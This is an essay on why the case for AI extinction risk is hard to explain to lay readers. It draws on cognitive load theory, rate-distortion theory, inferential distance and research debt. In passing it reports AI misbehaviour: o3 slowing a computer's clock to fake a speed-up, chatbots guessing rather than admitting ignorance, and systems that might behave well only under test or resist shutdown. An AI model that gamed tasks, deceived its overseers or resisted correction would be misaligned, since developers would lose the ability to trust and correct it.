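# Why AI Risk Is Hard to Explain: How Much Lies in the Subject and How Much in the Exposition

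## What there is to explain, and what "irreducible" means

AI risk, in its narrow sense, is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers, campaigners and bloggers try to explain it to lay audiences, meaning people who have no training in machine learning and have not read about the subject. This includes most lawmakers. The explainers disagree about why this is difficult. Some of the disagreement is about AI, but some of it arises because people call a subject impossible to simplify without saying for whom, in how many words, or for what purpose.

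### The argument and its two main ideas

The usual argument has four steps. *The Basic Case For Doom*, a blog post whose author wanted something plainer than the parables and philosophical asides common in this literature, gives them roughly like this:

1. AI developers will build superintelligence, which is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. It will pursue long-term goals.
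3. Its developers will not manage to make those goals the ones they want.
4. An AI with other goals would kill everyone or do something about as bad, such as taking control for good.

All four steps have to hold for the conclusion to follow. The post points out that a reader who gives each step a 50% chance arrives at one in sixteen, or about 6%, and its author's own figures of 50, 60, 30 and 70% give about the same result. So a reader can doubt every step and still end up with a risk worth worrying about, though multiplying the figures works only if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have come true.

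This is one of several arguments for AI risk. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists a close variant of it first, but some of the other nine don't require an AI with bad goals. For instance, AI might speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies, or give some group of people the power to bring about a future that everyone else would consider a catastrophe. Most short explanations are meant to convey the four-step version.

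This argument uses "goal" in a weak sense. *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, an essay for general readers, counts a system as having a goal if it tends to act in ways that make a certain outcome more likely, as a chess program's moves make a win more likely. A system can have goals in this sense without being conscious.

Step three is about misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The familiar case is a chatbot that makes up an answer. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* explains that guesses sometimes earn a reward during training, because they are sometimes right, while an honest "I don't know" earns nothing, so training strengthens the habit of guessing. The post classes this fault as misalignment rather than a lack of ability because the chatbot can say "I don't know", but its developers' rewards taught it to guess when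 they wanted honesty.

Step four relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a robot fetching coffee. The robot has no fear of death, but it can't deliver the coffee if a truck flattens it, so a robot clever enough to notice this will keep out of the truck's way. A footnote adds that the same robot would let itself be destroyed if that were the best way to deliver the coffee, since survival is only a means to that end. Resources are also useful for very different goals. An AI that computes digits of pi and an AI that makes diamonds could both use a great many factories.

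Both examples are easy to follow but convey less than the argument requires. A reader commenting on the chatbot post reasonably asked why, on this account, an ordinary software bug would not count as misalignment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that on the common definitions an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, though nobody expects such an AI to end the world.

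Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the argument, makes a similar point about instrumental convergence. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow even with no chance of getting caught, because the welfare of others and the rule of law matter too. Saying that power would be useful for many goals is weaker than saying that many agents will actually pursue it, and much weaker than saying that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the last claim supports step four. A listener who has understood the coffee robot example has grasped the first claim, and perhaps a little of the second.

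### What an explanation is for

How much that shortfall matters depends on what the listener should be able to do afterwards. Explainers tend to have one of three purposes, often without saying which.

The least demanding goal is for the listener to know that experts are worried. This takes names, positions and numbers, but no machine learning. *Why AI won't do what we want by default* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the foundations of today's AI, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within thirty years at 10–20%. Many people in the field have signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An honest explanation would also mention dissenters such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who regards the matter as an engineering problem like any other, and discuss how far to trust the numbers. AI Impacts treats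 expert opinion as an argument in its own right, citing median estimates that frequently fall between 0.4% and 5% in the relevant groups, but it also presents the objection that none of these groups has shown any skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. A listener can learn all this in a minute or two and still have no idea how an AI could get out of control.

A more ambitious explainer wants the listener to be able to say why, which requires the four steps and at least one reason to believe each. *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026) gives these reasons. The heads of the largest AI companies say openly that they are trying to build human-level or superhuman AI, and they spend billions on it. A factory owner would get more from an AI that runs the factory than from one that gives advice, so companies can make money by building systems that pursue goals.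 Developers grow and shape these systems rather than writing out their behavior line by line, so they cannot specify what a system will aim at or verify it afterwards. And agents that are better than humans at getting what they want, and that want something different, will arrange the world to suit themselves.

Step three alone can take a lot of reasoning to explain. In the older version of the problem, nobody could write a complete list of what people want. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes a self-driving car that stalled in a San Francisco street to avoid something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. With current methods, developers reward behavior that looks good to them, and *Why AI won't do what we want by default* describes what can follow. OpenAI's model o3, asked to make a program run faster, found a way to slow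 down the computer's clock. A sufficiently capable system might also behave well only during training, and a developer could not tell this from the results. Each of these reasons is fairly easy to state, but there are several, and a listener who remembers only the clock story has an anecdote about cheating with no obvious connection to extinction.

Judging a policy or answering an objection takes different material again, much of it about where the argument could fail. Commenters on *The Basic Case For Doom* ask typical questions, such as whether "superintelligent" means 10% smarter than a human or a hundred times smarter, whether the AI would have its own goals or goals that people gave it, and why alignment should be all or nothing when car safety improves gradually. The post gives readers it has persuaded very little to answer with. On policy, Yudkowsky and Soares want developers to stop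 building generally capable AI, many people at AI companies expect to solve the problem in the ordinary course of their work, and a middle group thinks a solution is possible with far more research and care. A lawmaker who can recite the four steps still cannot choose among these positions, because the choice depends on how hard step three is and whether developers will get a chance to correct their mistakes, and the step alone settles neither question.

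These kinds of content overlap less than one might think. Someone can give the reasons without knowing that any expert accepts them, or name every worried expert without being able to explain why they are worried.

### Why the same text is hard for one reader and easy for another

Educational psychologists have a theory that separates the difficulty of material from the difficulty of its presentation. Sweller (1994), in *Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design*, starts from the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment and can handle only a few items at a time. Some material consists of elements that make sense only in relation to one another, so the learner has to hold them in mind together. The more of these elements there are, the higher what Sweller calls the intrinsic load. Extraneous load is the extra effort that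 a poor presentation imposes.

Learning the symbols of the chemical elements is tedious because the list is long, but its intrinsic load is low, since nobody needs to think about chlorine to remember that Na stands for sodium. Solving a/b = c for a has a higher intrinsic load for a beginner, who must notice that b is in the denominator, see that multiplying the left side by b will remove it, do the same to the right side, cancel the two b's on the left, and so on. In *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023) count 28 elements in this process, all of which interact. For an expert they count one, because the expert retrieves the whole procedure from long-term memory as a single unit, which Sweller calls a schema.

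Intrinsic load therefore depends on both the material and what the learner already knows. A teacher can change it only by changing one or both of these.

Extraneous load is the part that better presentation can remove. Chen and colleagues compare two ways of printing the solution to a geometry problem. With the steps below the diagram, the reader has to hunt for each angle the text mentions and handle about eight elements. With the steps written into the diagram, the same problem may involve only two. Sweller adds that poor presentation does harm mainly when intrinsic load is already high, so redesigning easy material may make no noticeable difference.

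The argument for AI risk looks more like the equation than the list of symbols. To see the force of step four, a listener has to keep in mind that the system acts toward some goal, that its developers failed to choose that goal, that most goals make it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown, and that the system is more capable than the people who would want to stop it. If any one of these is missing, the conclusion looks silly, because a very capable AI with the right goals would be a benefit and an incompetent one with the wrong goals would only be a nuisance. Someone who has trained a neural network probably takes in "the developers did not choose its goals" as one familiar fact. A legislator may have to learn half a dozen new facts to understand it, starting with the fact that programmers do not write these programs in the usual way.

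Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have to learn the elements of the hardest material separately, by rote, before learning how they fit together. A leaflet or a two-minute conversation is too short for that.

A count of interacting elements for the AI argument, like the 28 for the equation, would deserve little trust. The method depends on an estimate of what the learner already knows, and Chen and colleagues concede that most of its applications are to well-structured tasks such as mathematics. In their example from expository prose, a paragraph about a rare genetic syndrome, they count at least 16 interacting elements for a novice, but another researcher might well divide the sentences differently. Cognitive load theory gives good grounds for thinking that some difficulty is removable and some is not, but it does not predict how much of a message a reader will miss in a text of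 a given length.

### A floor under the loss

The most useful idea for defining "irreducible" comes from information theory. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, studied how far a sender can compress a stream of letters if the receiver will tolerate some errors. He started with a table of distortions, which sets how bad it is for the receiver to get letter j when the sender meant letter i. Given that table and the statistics of the source, a function R(d) gives the rate of information the source requires when the average distortion may be as high as d. No code can beat this limit, but sufficiently long codes can come arbitrarily close to it. The function also gives the smallest average distortion possible at a given rate.

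*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (Arda and Yener, 2025) applies the idea to summaries and gives a toy example. A source produces one of four texts, 0000, 0001, 0011 or 0111, with equal probability. The permitted summaries are 0, 1, 00 and 111, and a table gives the distortion for every pairing of a summary with a text. If a summary is limited to one character, the best policy is to write 0 for the text 0000 and 1 for the others. The distortions are 0, 0, 1 and 2, an average of 0.75. The lowest average distortion falls to 0.25 with a limit of two characters and to zero with a limit of three.

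A summarizer that always writes 0 would score 0, 1, 2 and 3, an average of 1.5. A better summarizer could remove half of that. The other half comes from the one-character limit, and no amount of skill can remove it as long as each text is summarized separately.

But if the reader wants to know only whether the text contains a 1, the same one-character policy works perfectly, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. The floor drops from 0.75 to zero because the reader's purpose has changed, even though the texts and the length limit are the same.

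The cost table is hard to specify for human readers. Arda and Yener acknowledge that the best way to measure similarity between a text and its summary is still an open research topic, and for real texts they use distances between numerical representations produced by a language model. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (Claypoole, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure closer to what an explainer needs, the percentage of questions answerable from the full document that cannot be answered from the summary. An explainer could state the purpose of an explanation of AI risk as a list of questions that a reader should be able to answer afterwards.

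The definition then goes as follows. Fix an audience and a purpose. For any text t, let loss(t) be what a reader from that audience misses or gets wrong after reading it, measured against the purpose. Then

D(L) = the smallest loss(t) among all texts t of at most L words.

D(L) is the irreducible difficulty at that length. For an actual text within the limit, loss(t) − D(L) is the reducible difficulty, the part that a better text within the same limit would remove. D(L) never rises as L grows, since a writer allowed 500 words can always stop at 300, though a particular long text can be worse than a particular short one. Shannon's idea of a minimum loss at each length applies here, but his theorems do not, because they assume known probabilities and a fixed penalty for each kind of error, and human readers come with neither.

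The figures in this example and the rest of the table are invented. Suppose that explaining why AI might be dangerous takes eight points, the four steps and one reason for each. A lay reader knows three of them after reading an ordinary 300-word text, and would know five after reading the best possible text of that length. The ordinary text therefore loses five points, of which three are irreducible and two are reducible. The other rows of the table change the audience, the length or the purpose. All counts include points the reader already knew.

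| Reader | Words | Purpose | Points needed | After an ordinary text | After the best text | Irreducible loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader | 300 | Say why | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Lay reader | 2,000 | Say why | 8 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Machine-learning student | 300 | Say why | 8 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Lay reader | 300 | Know that experts are worried | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
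| Lay reader | 300 | Answer the main objections | 16 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 2 |

In the fourth row, the ordinary text gives arguments without mentioning who agrees with them, so the writer is responsible for the whole loss. In the last row, the reader also needs the main objection to each step and a reply to it, and most of the loss would remain however the text was rewritten. The difficulty is mostly irreducible in the first and last rows and reducible in the other three. Whether it is irreducible depends on the audience, length and purpose, so no one can answer the question without specifying them.

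The arithmetic gives every point equal weight and leaves out false beliefs, which are also a real loss. *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* stresses that nothing in the argument requires an AI to be evil or to hate anyone. A reader who finishes a short text expecting a machine to wake up one day and rebel has misunderstood this, and a tally of missing points would not include the mistake.

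Nobody can observe D(L) directly. Claypoole and colleagues plot what they call operational curves, which show how well a particular summarizing method has done at each length. Such a curve gives an upper bound on D(L), because the floor cannot be higher than a level a writer has already reached. Even a hundred bad 300-word texts would therefore not prove that 300 words are too few, though a single excellent one could refute the claim. Anyone who thinks the floor is high needs another kind of argument, for instance that the points depend on one another, that the audience lacks most of them, and that the text has no room to supply them.

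People hold four views of why AI risk is hard to explain. The first is that part of the content is technical and the inferential distance is long, meaning that many unfamiliar steps separate what listeners already accept from the conclusion, so D(L) stays high at any length a lay audience will read. The second is that most of the loss is reducible and reflects research debt, the work of understanding that a field leaves to newcomers because nobody explained its ideas well. *Deadly by Default* illustrates this view with its complaint that the material is scattered and that its author knows of no short standalone account. Grace (2022) lists holes in the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, and those who think the holes are serious hold a third view, that the argument is hard to explain because it is unfinished. The fourth is that attention and trust matter more than understanding,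 since even a text that reaches the floor does nothing for people who never open it or do not believe its writer.

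## The view that part of the difficulty belongs to the subject

People who hold this view can agree that AI risk has had many bad explainers. They think even a perfect explainer would need more time than lay audiences usually give, because many steps separate what those audiences already know from the conclusion.

### Going back far enough

The term comes from LessWrong, an internet forum where people regularly discuss AI risk. Its glossary entry *Inferential Distance* defines it as the number of steps or concepts that one person must share with another before the point can get across. The distance therefore depends on the listener, like the difficulty of the equation in the previous section.

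Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) describes what happens when a speaker misjudges how many steps of reasoning a listener needs. A biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist finds this a strong argument, having learned how much simplicity has mattered in science from Newton to Einstein. Someone who doesn't know that history finds it only mildly interesting, since simple explanations are not much help with office politics or a broken car. The listener decides the biologist is infatuated with a theory, the biologist decides nonscientists are idiots, and neither suspects that a step is missing. In the failures Yudkowsky has seen, the speaker usually goes back one step when two or more are needed.

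Yudkowsky recommends beginning with what the audience already accepts and supporting each later statement with earlier ones. He adds that a speaker loses people by visibly giving an argument more weight than they yet have reason to give it. He traces the whole problem to human evolution. In small bands without writing, he argues, everyone shared the same background knowledge, so a person who had found an oasis never had to explain why water was worth having. He offers no evidence for this history, but the advice would be sound without it.

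People who explain AI risk can easily repeat the biologist's mistake. Suppose a speaker tells a legislator that an advanced AI might resist shutdown. The legislator asks why, and the speaker answers that a system can't achieve its goal once it is off. That answer is usually enough for people who work on AI risk, but the legislator has never heard that a program could have a goal. The speaker then explains that training strengthens whatever behavior earns rewards, which can produce a system that steers toward some outcome. The legislator asks why the programmers don't delete the goal, and the speaker says that they never wrote it and no line of code contains it. When the legislator asks whether they could at least test for it, the speaker says they can try, but a capable system might behave well only during the tests. The legislator's questions are all reasonable, and answering them takes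 four steps of explanation when the speaker had planned on one.

Some texts openly assume that readers already know the basic arguments. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons why he thought advanced AI would kill everyone. He assumed that readers already understood orthogonality (the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal) and instrumental convergence, and told everyone else to find a different introduction.

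Even listeners who know machine learning are often unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, a concept that step four depends on. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate courses or professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

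The figure probably overstates how far away they are, though. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Only 37% knew more than the name of instrumental convergence, so at least 14% accepted something close to the idea while knowing at most its name. Respondents familiar with the term were also less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (29% against 41%). Missing steps could explain this difference, but it could also arise because worried people presumably read more about the subject. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted took part, which is another reason not to rely on the difference.

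### How a chain loses listeners

Suppose an argument has five steps and 80% of an audience understands each one. If understanding one step makes a listener neither more nor less likely to understand another, the share of the audience with the whole argument is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Two thirds of the audience have missed at least one of the five steps, even though most people understood each one. With ten steps, only 11% would follow them all. For half of the audience to follow all five, 87% would have to understand each one.

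The earlier calculation, in which four steps at 50% gave about 6%, estimated how likely the conclusion is to be true. This one estimates how many people can follow the argument, and the result would be the same for a proof in geometry. But losing a step does more harm to some arguments than to others, and the argument for AI risk looks silly if even one step is missing.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, since people who follow the first step are probably more likely to follow the second. If the same 20% of the audience got lost at every step, 80% would still follow the whole argument, but if each step lost a different 20%, nobody would. So a speaker who knows only that each step is clear to 80% of the audience can't tell whether most people followed the whole argument or none did.

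Many more people can follow the whole argument in a conversation. If the speaker checks after each step and explains it differently to anyone who missed it, and this second attempt also works 80% of the time, each step reaches 96% of listeners. About 82% then understand all five steps. A single listener needs six explanations on average instead of five, because only one step in five needs repeating. A writer can't check who is lost, so getting the same result in print would take both versions of every step, or ten explanations in all.

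### Short or convincing

Much of the dispute about length came up in one LessWrong discussion. A professional forecaster of asset prices who was new to the subject complained that the standard pages on orthogonality and instrumental convergence were far too long. The forecaster thought that people who are more than 90% sure of a conclusion should not need that much space to explain why.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied that a true claim may have no explanation that is both short and convincing. A short explanation leaves some people's reasonable objections unanswered, while a very long one can answer them all. He added that someone who understands a specific point of cutting-edge research should be able to explain it properly to a layperson, but "by the time you're done they won't be a lay person any more".

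This is partly true by definition, because nobody can learn a body of material and still count as someone who has never learned it. It is also a reminder that a full explanation of a hard point is a course of instruction and takes as long as one. Another participant in the discussion had spent twelve years explaining technical findings at work. In that participant's experience, an answer might take five minutes to work out and a few seconds to tell colleagues, but demonstrating it to other people regularly took more than a day of preparation and up to several hours of presentation. The demonstration took longer because other people needed background that the colleagues already had.

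Still, Miles was talking about points of cutting-edge research, and it isn't obvious that the basic argument for AI risk is one. A person can give the four steps and a reason for each without being a machine-learning researcher, just as a person can know why surgeons wash their hands without being a microbiologist.

The forecaster conceded that quantum mechanics has no short, convincing explanation but thought that accurate forecasts usually have one, citing Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. This is a fair challenge, since the conclusion about AI is a forecast. But the explanation of a forecast may be short because the reader already shares the forecaster's background knowledge. "The government will lose because prices have doubled" is fairly convincing to anyone who has lived through an election. A reader who had never heard of elections would need several pages of explanation, even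 though the forecast would be just as accurate.

### Many listeners, one text

Yudkowsky begins the list of reasons he published in 2022 by saying that he had tried several times to write a well-organized version and failed. He found that readers have different ideas about why humanity would survive and "want to hear different obviously key points addressed first". Some get loudly upset if he begins with somebody else's key point. He published what he called a poorly organized list because he thought the alternative was to publish nothing.

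Suppose there are ten common objections, and each takes 150 words to answer. A text for everyone needs 1,500 words, though a person who holds only three of the objections needs just 450 of them. A speaker can ask which three the listener holds and answer only those. To do the same, a writer would need 120 different texts, one for every possible set of three, and a way to get the right one to each reader.

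The order of the ten replies can make this worse. If it is unrelated to this reader's concerns, the reader gets through about 260 words on average before reaching the first relevant reply, and about 1,240 before finishing the third relevant one. Many people will have stopped reading by then, some of them convinced that the writer has no answer.

Field's survey provides real opinions for the same calculation. It included five sceptical statements: that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, that catastrophic risks are overstated, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Between 17% and 43% of respondents agreed with each. The percentages add up to 174, so the average respondent agreed with 1.74 of the five. At 150 words per reply, answering all five would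 take 750 words, of which the average respondent would need about 260.

The number of replies needed varies widely around the average, because several of these beliefs tend to go together. Some respondents would need most of the replies and others none. And 150 words is probably too few to answer a claim as broad as "the risks are overstated", or for an answer that provokes a further objection. Even so, knowing the listener makes the explanation much shorter without leaving out anything the listener needs. Websites that let readers choose questions from a menu provide part of this benefit in writing, provided readers can recognize their doubts there.

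### Five words for thousands

The strictest proposed limit on how complicated an idea can be if a group has to act on it together comes from Raymond Arnold's *You Get About Five Words* (2019). The limit isn't specific to AI. Arnold starts with one person talking to another for three hours every workday for a year. At 100 words a minute, the speaker can communicate 4.3 million words, and the listener can ask questions throughout. The number of words that can be communicated falls as the group grows.

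| People to coordinate | What they can be expected to share |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Real conversation |
| 10 | A few books, perhaps 200,000 words |
| 100 | Several blog posts, or one book's worth for keen readers |
| 1,000 | One blog post |
| Many thousands | About five words |

Arnold's example was a slogan in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible. Its organizers said the movement was "talent constrained" and explained in careful posts that it lacked people with certain rare skills. But many people heard that it needed talented people, and some of them applied for jobs, did not get them, and felt misled.

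Arnold says at the top of the post that all the numbers are made up or poorly sourced. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post in its comments, observed that it starts with a real calculation but gives less and less justification for the later numbers, until it is "basically an assertion". Another commenter, Benquo, thought the lowest number was far too low, and described a group of about two million people who recite a 245-word creed twice a day and read through an 80,000-word text together every year. Arnold accepted that organized reading and social pressure can do this, but the claim was about what happens to a complicated message when nobody makes a special effort to preserve it.

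Arnold later suggested a firmer basis for the number five. A message for a very large group has to fit into working memory, which holds between three and seven chunks. Filan pointed out that a chunk can be much bigger than a word, and Arnold agreed that this would allow more than five words. A chunk is close to what Sweller calls a schema, so how much a message can say depends on what the audience already knows. "Pandemic" is one chunk for nearly everybody. "Instrumental convergence" is one chunk for a specialist, but explaining it to anyone else takes several sentences, which is too much for a five-chunk message.

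Coordination also has stricter requirements than understanding, because people who must act together need a shared message, while people can come to understand AI risk from different books.

Filan also asked why a complicated idea shouldn't reach thousands of people whole, if one person can explain it fully to another and the second can explain it to a third. Filan guessed that details get lost in the retelling, although people might also improve the message as they pass it on. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) describes a related experiment, in which online workers shortened 16 abstracts of medical papers in five rounds, from about 2,000 characters each down to 64. Each worker saw only the previous worker's version. Other workers shortened the original abstracts directly to the same lengths, so any difference between the two sets of summaries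 came from the retelling and not from the length limit.

At equal length, the retold summaries gave the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than summaries made from the original. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers who did not smoke had lower death rates, and the last summary in one chain contradicted this. When the previous summary was among the best, the next one kept most kinds of fact at least as well as a summary made from the original, but it was still less likely to give the conclusion correctly. These were medical findings, not arguments, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI risk. The experiment does show that a message can lose its main point as it passes from person to person, even when there is room to include it.

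### What a patient listener would still need

One way to sort these limits is to imagine a curious lay listener with a free afternoon and a good teacher. Any limits that disappear under these conditions came from the listener's lack of time or from the format, and the rest come from the content, given what the listener already knows.

Arnold's limit disappears, and it isn't specific to AI risk, since no one can fit a bread recipe into five words either. Retelling does no damage, because the teacher knows the argument first-hand. Varied objections cause much less trouble, because the teacher has to answer only this listener's, in whatever order the listener raises them. The chain of argument is also much less fragile, because the teacher can repair a missed step before moving on. Miles's explanation of why many concepts never reach most people also points to a limit on the listener's side.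 He said that most people don't really want to know, so the hard part is staying interesting for long enough.

An explanation still has to go through the steps in order, and its length can be roughly estimated. The four steps, a reason for each, and six background facts about how developers build these systems make fourteen points. At 150 words each, they come to 2,100 words, and replies to three objections bring the total to 2,550. At Arnold's speaking rate, this takes about 26 minutes. The number of facts and the words per point are guesses, and if both were twice as high, the conversation would last well over an hour. Either way, the explanation would be much longer than a leaflet or a television interview and much shorter than training in machine learning.

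So the first view is right about short texts, but too pessimistic if it implies that lay people can't follow the argument at all. It is more convincing when readers have to do something harder with what they learn. A lawmaker who has to judge whether developers could correct a misaligned system in time needs to know how training works and why proposed methods of control might fail. Miles's remark about the layperson who stops being one begins to apply to that lawmaker.

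Counting steps also leaves out the strangeness of the ideas, which even a patient listener might struggle with. *Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder* (2022), a post by someone who had often tried to discuss AI safety with outsiders, lists eight reasons why this is difficult, and the number of steps in the argument is not among them. Several concern the field's standing, such as its youth and its shortage of peer-reviewed papers, and an explainer can do little about those. But the first is that the ideas are strange, and that one lifetime is too short to give anybody a feel for how fast technology can move. A listener can accept every step of the argument and still find the conclusion unbelievable because nothing in their experience resembles it.

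## The view that poor exposition is the main obstacle

People who think poor exposition is the main obstacle can agree that the argument for AI risk has several interdependent steps, but they think most lay readers have never seen those steps explained well. In their view, existing introductions lose readers through faults that a careful writer could fix, and few people have had much reason to fix them.

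### Research debt

*Research Debt* (2017), by Chris Olah and Shan Carter, is a well-known account from within machine learning of how a field ends up with bad explanations. It compares learning a subject to research level with climbing a mountain that each generation of researchers makes taller. Newcomers expect the climb to be hard and even take pride in it, but Olah and Carter think it could be far easier. Programmers talk of technical debt when they write code quickly and leave the awkward parts for later. Researchers run up a similar debt when they publish an idea and move on before anyone has worked out how to explain it.

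Olah and Carter's essay lists four forms of research debt, and *Distillation & Pedagogy*, by Raemon, reproduces the list for readers of a forum on AI alignment. Some important ideas have no good explanation. Others remain undigested, because nobody has found the analogies and language that would make them easy. Researchers also get stuck with the first terms and notation tried, which is why physicists call an object with extra electrons "negative". The fourth form is noise, meaning so many papers that nobody can tell which are worth reading. Olah and Carter think experts mostly experience research debt as noise.

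Writing about AI risk has at least some of this debt. The word "misalignment", for example, covers everything from a chatbot that guesses at answers to a machine that takes over the world.

The essay also explains why bad explanations waste so much time. In a group of *N* researchers who all want to understand one another, each spends *a* hours explaining their own ideas and *b* hours understanding each colleague's, for a total of *a* + *b*(*N* − 1) hours. Suppose a careless explanation takes 10 hours to write and 2 to understand, and a careful one takes 20 hours to write and 1 to understand. In a group of 11, each member spends 30 hours either way. In a group of 101, each member spends 210 hours if the explanations are careless and 120 if they are careful. The savings are larger still for a public text. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second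 would save about 28 hours in total.

This calculation assumes that readers make up for a bad explanation by working harder. Researchers often do, because they need the result. Lay readers don't need it and will probably stop reading, so they never understand most of what the writer failed to explain well.

Olah and Carter argue that researchers don't write better explanations mainly because explaining takes time away from getting results, and academic institutions don't treat it as a real contribution. A person who wants to specialize in it has no career path and few role models. They also consider the possibility that researchers like their work to look difficult, but in their experience most good researchers don't care much about that. A good explanation often changes the idea itself, and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so researchers can't just hand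 the job to someone who knows less.

drossbucket's *Research debt, double distilled* (2017) gives a personal example. Its author finished a physics thesis, loved physics, felt bad at research and wanted to get out of academia. People who enjoy going over known ground again and again tend to disappear from a profession that rewards only new results, the post argues. It is nevertheless optimistic about what others could achieve. Truly excellent explainers are probably rare, but improving on current explanations looks like a "very, very easy target" once somebody puts resources into it.

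Olah and Carter similarly complain that people see mediocre explanations so often that they assume these are the best possible, and treat a brilliant one as a miracle. In the terms used earlier, people mistake the lowest loss anyone has achieved for D(L), the lowest loss possible at that length. The two could be far apart if hardly anyone has tried to do better.

### What happened to Distill

The essay appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah and others founded to reduce research debt in machine learning. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) says the field was producing new methods rapidly without authoritative sources. Distill's founders thought that if a journal published explanations and interactive articles, universities would count them as publications, and more people would write them.

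Distill (2021) announced in July that it would take a one-year break, which might become permanent. Its editors no longer believed that a journal would make institutions take articles more seriously. Open-minded institutions had taken good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones had not changed their minds because of a journal. The editors now thought the main bottleneck was the effort each article took, along with the unusual combination of scientific and design skills it required. Volunteer editors had spent 50 hours or more improving the diagrams and writing of some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article of their own, and several burned out.

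This suggests that lack of credit explains less than the 2017 essay assumed. It also shows a limit of the word "reducible". The best possible text may be one that nobody has the time or skill to write, so a loss that is reducible in principle can still be very hard to reduce.

For a basic introduction to AI risk, though, the effort required is not much of an excuse for poor exposition. An introduction needs no interactive diagrams, and a good one could serve a very large audience. Fifty hours of editing would save more time than it took if it saved each of 100,000 readers two seconds.

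### Three failures and a rewrite

*The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, a 2024 LessWrong post ("Yud" is Yudkowsky), tries to improve particular explanations of AI risk. Its author thinks that explainers often shorten and simplify the words of an argument without thinking enough about the information in them, and gives three examples.

The first is a failure to adapt concepts to a reader unfamiliar with the subject. It concerns the "powerful black boxes" argument from AI Impacts' list of ten arguments. Here are paraphrases of the original summary and the post's rewrite.

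| Step | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People have developed technology mainly by understanding the mechanisms involved. | People have developed technology mostly by understanding the systems it relies on. |
| 2 | Developers make current AI by repeatedly modifying random systems toward the behavior they want instead of building it by hand, so they do not understand the mechanisms it ends up using. | Current AI comes from machine learning. A computer learns to produce the outputs people want, but nobody tells it how. Often nobody knows how or why an AI does what it does. |
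| 3 | Systems with poorly understood mechanisms are more likely than well-understood ones to have unwanted consequences. | Since people don't understand why an AI works as it does, it could easily behave in unpredictable and unwanted ways. |
| 4 | If such systems are powerful, the unwanted consequences may be catastrophic in scale. | If the AI is powerful, unwanted behavior could be catastrophic. |

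The biggest change is in step 2. The original states it in one 37-word sentence, and the post's author expects most people to understand every word without understanding the sentence. Someone who knows the concept will recognize it, but a newcomer has to combine random systems, repeated modification, desired behavior and unknown mechanisms all at once. The rewrite uses three sentences. It starts with a name the reader may have heard, leaves out the random starting point and the repeated changes, and ends with the fact that matters for the next step.

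The rewrite also has drawbacks. It omits what training does to a system, which helps explain why programmers can't just find the bad goal and delete it. It also changes step 3 from a comparison, that poorly understood systems go wrong more often, to the stronger claim that an AI "could easily" misbehave.

The rewrite is also longer than the original (103 words versus 78), so if lay readers understood it better, the extra length might be part of the reason.

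The post also includes a version by the AI model Claude, which describes developers as repeatedly tweaking random systems until the systems do what people want. The author thought Claude had done better on steps 1 and 3 and worse on steps 2 and 4. A commenter preferred Claude's step 2 because the author's contains the word "output", which the commenter thought an average person wouldn't understand in this context. The author had deliberately looked for obscure language but had apparently missed some.

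The second failure is keeping the wrong information. A friend of the author made a poster about the difference between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do many different kinds of task. It showed a narrow AI learning chess by playing it, and an AGI inventing a chess AI to use as a tool. The author's partner concluded that an AGI is an AI that makes chess AIs. An AGI might do that, but the main point is that it can do many things. The author's replacement poster therefore shows separate narrow AIs for chess, chemistry and coding beside one system doing several tasks. The author was not very satisfied with this poster either, and called the concept difficult to communicate.

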